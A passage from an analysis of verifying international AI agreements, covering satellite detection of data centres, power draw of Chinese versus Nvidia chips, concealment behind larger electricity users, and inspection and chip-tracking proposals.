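Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find unconcealed data centres above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has large cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. A data centre of about 1 MW can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one of about 100 kW fits in a 12-metre container.

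The 10 MW limit comes from one test of an automated classifier, which identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A site using Chinese chips would be somewhat easier to find because they use more power for the same work. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 13,200 Ascend 910Cs, since each has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. At 1.55 kW each, they would need about 20 MW.

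Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A gigawatt site full of 910Cs would have at least 350,000 H100e, well above that range. Horinger, at 81,000 H100e, falls within the range.

Electricity records alone may not identify a data centre, because smelters and bitcoin mines also draw a large, steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and in western Inner Mongolia the regional government owns that company.

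A small cluster can be hidden behind the meter of a larger electricity user. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 2,000 chips needs 3.3 MW, and that fewer than a thousand sites are large enough to keep this under 20% of their load. Hiding 714 MW in such clusters would take about 216 sites, more than a fifth of those available, and people at every site would have to keep the secret. A single training run is much easier to hide. The study calculates that a run of 10²⁶ operations, large enough that several proposed agreements would ban it or require a licence, could use about 130 sites with only 16 chips each.

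Inspections would fill many of these gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using satellite images, infrared images and public reports to choose suspect sites, which inspectors would then visit. Suppliers' records could also help, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onward. A government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips drawing 6 MW, but fewer than 20 factories in the world make the necessary chips. For China, the system would have to cover SMIC's factories and find the chips that smugglers have already brought in.
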